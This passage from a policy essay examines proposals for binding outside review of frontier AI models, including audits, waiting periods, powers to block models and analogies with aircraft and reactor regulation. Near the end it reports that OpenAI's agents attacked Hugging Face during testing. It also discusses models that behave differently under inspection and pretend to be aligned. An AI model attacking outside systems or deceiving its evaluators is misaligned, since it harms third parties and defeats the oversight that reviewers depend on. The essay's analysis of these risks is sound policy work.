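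Two California bills deal with the reviewers. As introduced in 2025, AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with the state. An early version of SB 813 would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI models, and would have given the developer of a certified model some protection from later lawsuits over harm. The review would not have been binding, since a developer who failed it could still have released the model, though without that protection. Amodei opposes this kind of protection, at least in federal law. He thinks companies should remain liable for harm they carelessly cause even when they have complied with every safety rule.

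China comes closest to letting reviewers hold a release. Under rules from 2023, a company must complete a security assessment before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion, and the service has to wait until regulators are satisfied. Many Western safety advocates want reviewers to have this kind of power, but China uses it mostly to control a different danger. Much of the assessment is about whether the model will produce content that the government forbids. The rules also don't cover a model that a company uses only internally.

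### Proposals for a power to block

Anthropic used to campaign mainly for transparency laws such as SB 53. In June 2026, Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI was advancing much faster than legislation. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he wanted Trump's order to go further and require testing for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Under his proposal, a government agency could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk, or withdraw one already in use.

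Anthropic's accompanying framework, summarised in The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, would apply only to developers that train models using more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These companies would have to publish a risk report at least every six months, report serious security incidents within 15 days and hire at least one independent evaluator.

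On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five elements for a federal law. Two are risk assessments, which would cover internal training and use as well as release, and embedded evaluators. The other three could each stop a developer from going ahead:

- Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models, and the government could block those it judged unsafe.
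- A developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successors.
- Regulators could block the training or use of a model whose capabilities had passed set limits without a matching improvement in its safeguards.

The waiting period is unusual because it starts automatically, whether or not anyone has found a problem. It gives reviewers time to look, so they avoid the position of Thiokol's engineers, who had to prove overnight that *Challenger* would fail. But if reviewers find a danger on day 80, they will still need one of the powers to block, or the developer can go ahead when the period ends.

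Anthropic plans to try a 14-day waiting period on its own models. Dario Amodei said he would extend the delay to the training of the company's next model if he was not satisfied with progress on safety and security by January, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). Both steps are voluntary, and nobody outside the company can enforce them.

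The value of a power to block a model depends on what the government has to prove before using it. Calvin criticised an earlier, leaked draft bill from Anthropic because he thought it set an "enormously high bar" for blocking a model and would have overridden much state law. thezvi found that draft stronger than a rival bill in some respects and weaker in others. In his November essay, Amodei writes that a federal law should mainly set a minimum and leave states free to go further, which answers the complaint about state law. La Nación's summary of the essay, *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, refers only to "unacceptable risk", which leaves the standard of proof for Congress to settle.

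Others think even a strong version would be too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control. Amodei thinks a halt is neither feasible nor desirable. He believes companies can build AI safely, and he doesn't want authoritarian states to build it first.

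OpenAI published its own proposal for shared capability thresholds within hours of Amodei's essay. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, had called for common measures of AI progress in an essay of 22 November, according to People Matters. Under the proposal, a developer would have to stop at a threshold if it lacked evidence about its safeguards. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* concedes that applying the standards "will inevitably require some degree of judgment". If each company judged its own safeguards, the thresholds would add little to companies' existing frameworks.

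### What an auditor could vouch for

An agency with the power to block a model needs findings it can rely on. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that independent auditors check developers' safety claims using confidential information, and that they examine the whole company instead of one model at a time. The paper grades audits by how much confidence they justify:

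| Level | What it involves | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The best of current practice, with heavy reliance on what the company provides | Recommended as a starting point for all frontier AI |
| 2 | More confidential information, less trust in the company's statements and a broader look at the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| 3 | Still fewer assumptions | Not yet feasible |
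| 4 | Enough to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

METR's work at Anthropic is probably closer to the second level than the first, because METR can see internal systems for itself. But an auditor at that level still can't rule out that the company is hiding something important. If a law required auditors to certify a model as safe, they would have to claim more confidence than their methods can justify.

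Brundage and colleagues warn that accurate audit findings can also become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep adjusting their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds and withdraw it automatically when those conditions change. They would combine occasional deep reviews of things that change slowly, such as a company's safety culture, with continuous automated checks on the rest.

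The paper recommends keeping auditors honest by having them disclose their financial ties, use standard terms so that a company can't shop for a lenient auditor, and observe cooling-off periods before moving to or from the industry. It also proposes an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit body that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Researchers reforming pollution audits in Gujarat addressed the same problem by changing who chose and paid the auditor.

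None of this would oblige a developer to obey an audit. The paper relies on other people to give the findings force, including insurers, government buyers and sometimes regulators. A developer with a bad audit might lose a defence contract, for example. That could be a strong incentive, but a company with enough private customers could accept the loss. (Some of the paper's many contributors work at organisations that evaluate AI models, including METR, so they have a professional interest in more auditing as well as experience of it.)

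### Are the tests good enough?

A common objection to binding review is that nobody yet knows how to test AI models reliably. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024), Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, warned that premature regulation could be badly designed and hold back progress, and that a mature understanding of the risks could easily take decades. He suggested that companies instead adopt rough safety practices early and keep revising them. Policymakers could encourage this without imposing detailed rules or waiting for the science to mature.

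Tests can also become less useful when developers aim for good scores. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market in which developers, customers and regulators all react to published results. When the simulated evaluators kept part of a test's design secret, scores matched customer satisfaction better on most tests but worse on a few. These results are little direct evidence about safety, but they suggest that secrecy alone won't keep a test reliable.

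One reply is that holding a model back can give time to improve the tests. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because the models were too weak to show the behaviour that worries researchers, whereas they have plenty to study in today's models. Another reply is that reviewers can often check simpler things than whether a model is safe, such as whether the developer monitored every test run or fixed a known vulnerability.

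The objection is strongest against a power to block a model based on one uncertain test. If there are too many false alarms, a hold would do more harm than good, as in the invented example of the reviewer and the manager. Nobody seems to have measured the false-alarm rate of AI safety tests, and a missed catastrophe could do far more harm than in that example. People who disagree about binding review are often guessing at both the false-alarm rate and the harm from a missed catastrophe.

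The rules can also go out of date. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that a model's abilities depend increasingly on the software around it and the computing power used to run it, so a limit based on training alone may soon miss dangerous systems. They would regulate large developers as companies, as the United States does with banks and insurers. Anthropic's framework partly takes this approach, since its criteria include a company's revenue and research spending as well as its computing power. It also provides for a yearly review of the criteria.

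### Speed and competition with China

If a company trains a new frontier model every six months, a delay of 60 to 90 days would take up between a third and a half of that time, while Anthropic's own 14-day trial would take up about 8%. The actual setback should be smaller, since the company could still use its previous model for research and sell the new one to customers in the meantime. But it would still fall behind rivals that don't have to wait, which is why both Anthropic and OpenAI want rules that apply to everyone.

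A US law wouldn't apply to companies in China. Trump has argued for lighter rules because China might catch up, and he rejected the first draft of the June order because he didn't want to "get in the way" of the American lead. Amodei answers that the United States can protect its lead by other means. He would block exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, cut off remote access to data centres, and guard model weights more closely. He would also crack down on distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. He has asked Congress to pass three bills to tighten export controls.

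Whether this works depends on the size of the lead and how effective the controls are. If American companies are nine months ahead, a single three-month delay cuts the lead to six. If they have to wait again for each new model, the lead could disappear unless the controls slow Chinese developers by about as much. thezvi thinks the lead is large enough to allow more caution than Amodei proposes. Congress could reduce the risk by tightening the controls first, although that would postpone the safety rules.

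### Who gains from strict rules

Another objection is that regulation would benefit established companies. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, an opinion article, argues that only large companies could afford to comply with the rules Amodei wants, so start-ups would fail and Anthropic would face less competition. It says the rules would also hurt open-source models, which may be the greatest long-term threat to companies like Anthropic.

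The thresholds in Anthropic's June framework would partly address this by exempting a start-up with little revenue and a modest research budget, however much computing power it used. The start-up would have to comply once it grew large enough to compete seriously, but by then it could probably afford a risk report. The exemption is risky because a small company might train a harmful model cheaply. Anthropic expects the computing power needed for a dangerous model to fall, and wants to eventually base the thresholds on what models can do.

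Established companies could also gain influence over the review. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own embedded evaluators, and experts told Reuters that this raises doubts about the evaluators' independence. A regulator could remove this problem by assigning the evaluators and paying them from a common fund. But the companies also know more about testing frontier models than almost anyone else, so a new agency would probably still have to ask them for help in writing its tests.

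### Where the comparison with aircraft and reactors fails

Amodei offers the FAA as a model for AI regulation. Developers would have to pass a technical inspection before release, as aircraft makers do. This would put the burden of proof on the developer and give someone outside the company the final decision. In other ways, the comparison between AI models and airliners is weak.

The FAA approves a design that then stays mostly the same, and the manufacturer needs approval for significant changes. AI developers change their products all the time. If every change needed a new certificate, an AI regulator would either halt the industry or start approving changes without reviewing them. It would have to decide which changes matter, which is hard because a small change to an AI model can have unexpected effects.

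An AI model can also cause harm before its release, whereas an airliner can't hurt passengers until it carries them. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during testing, before OpenAI had released the models they ran on. A reactor is a better comparison, because regulators must license it before anyone starts it up. But engineers can calculate roughly how much power a reactor will produce before they build it, whereas AI developers often find out what a model can do only after training it. A regulator deciding whether to allow a training run would therefore know much less than one deciding whether to allow a reactor to start.

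Unlike an engine, an AI model may behave differently when it is being inspected. Anthropic wants its evaluators to understand how a test can go wrong when a model only pretends to be aligned, a problem that neither the FAA nor the nuclear regulator has faced. The FAA can also ground every aircraft of an approved design that turns out to be dangerous, but no agency can withdraw every copy of a model once strangers have its weights.

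A new AI agency would probably face a shortage of experts, much like the FAA's shortage of engineers to oversee Boeing. It would have to hire from the same small group of experts as the companies it reviews, and those companies can pay them far more.
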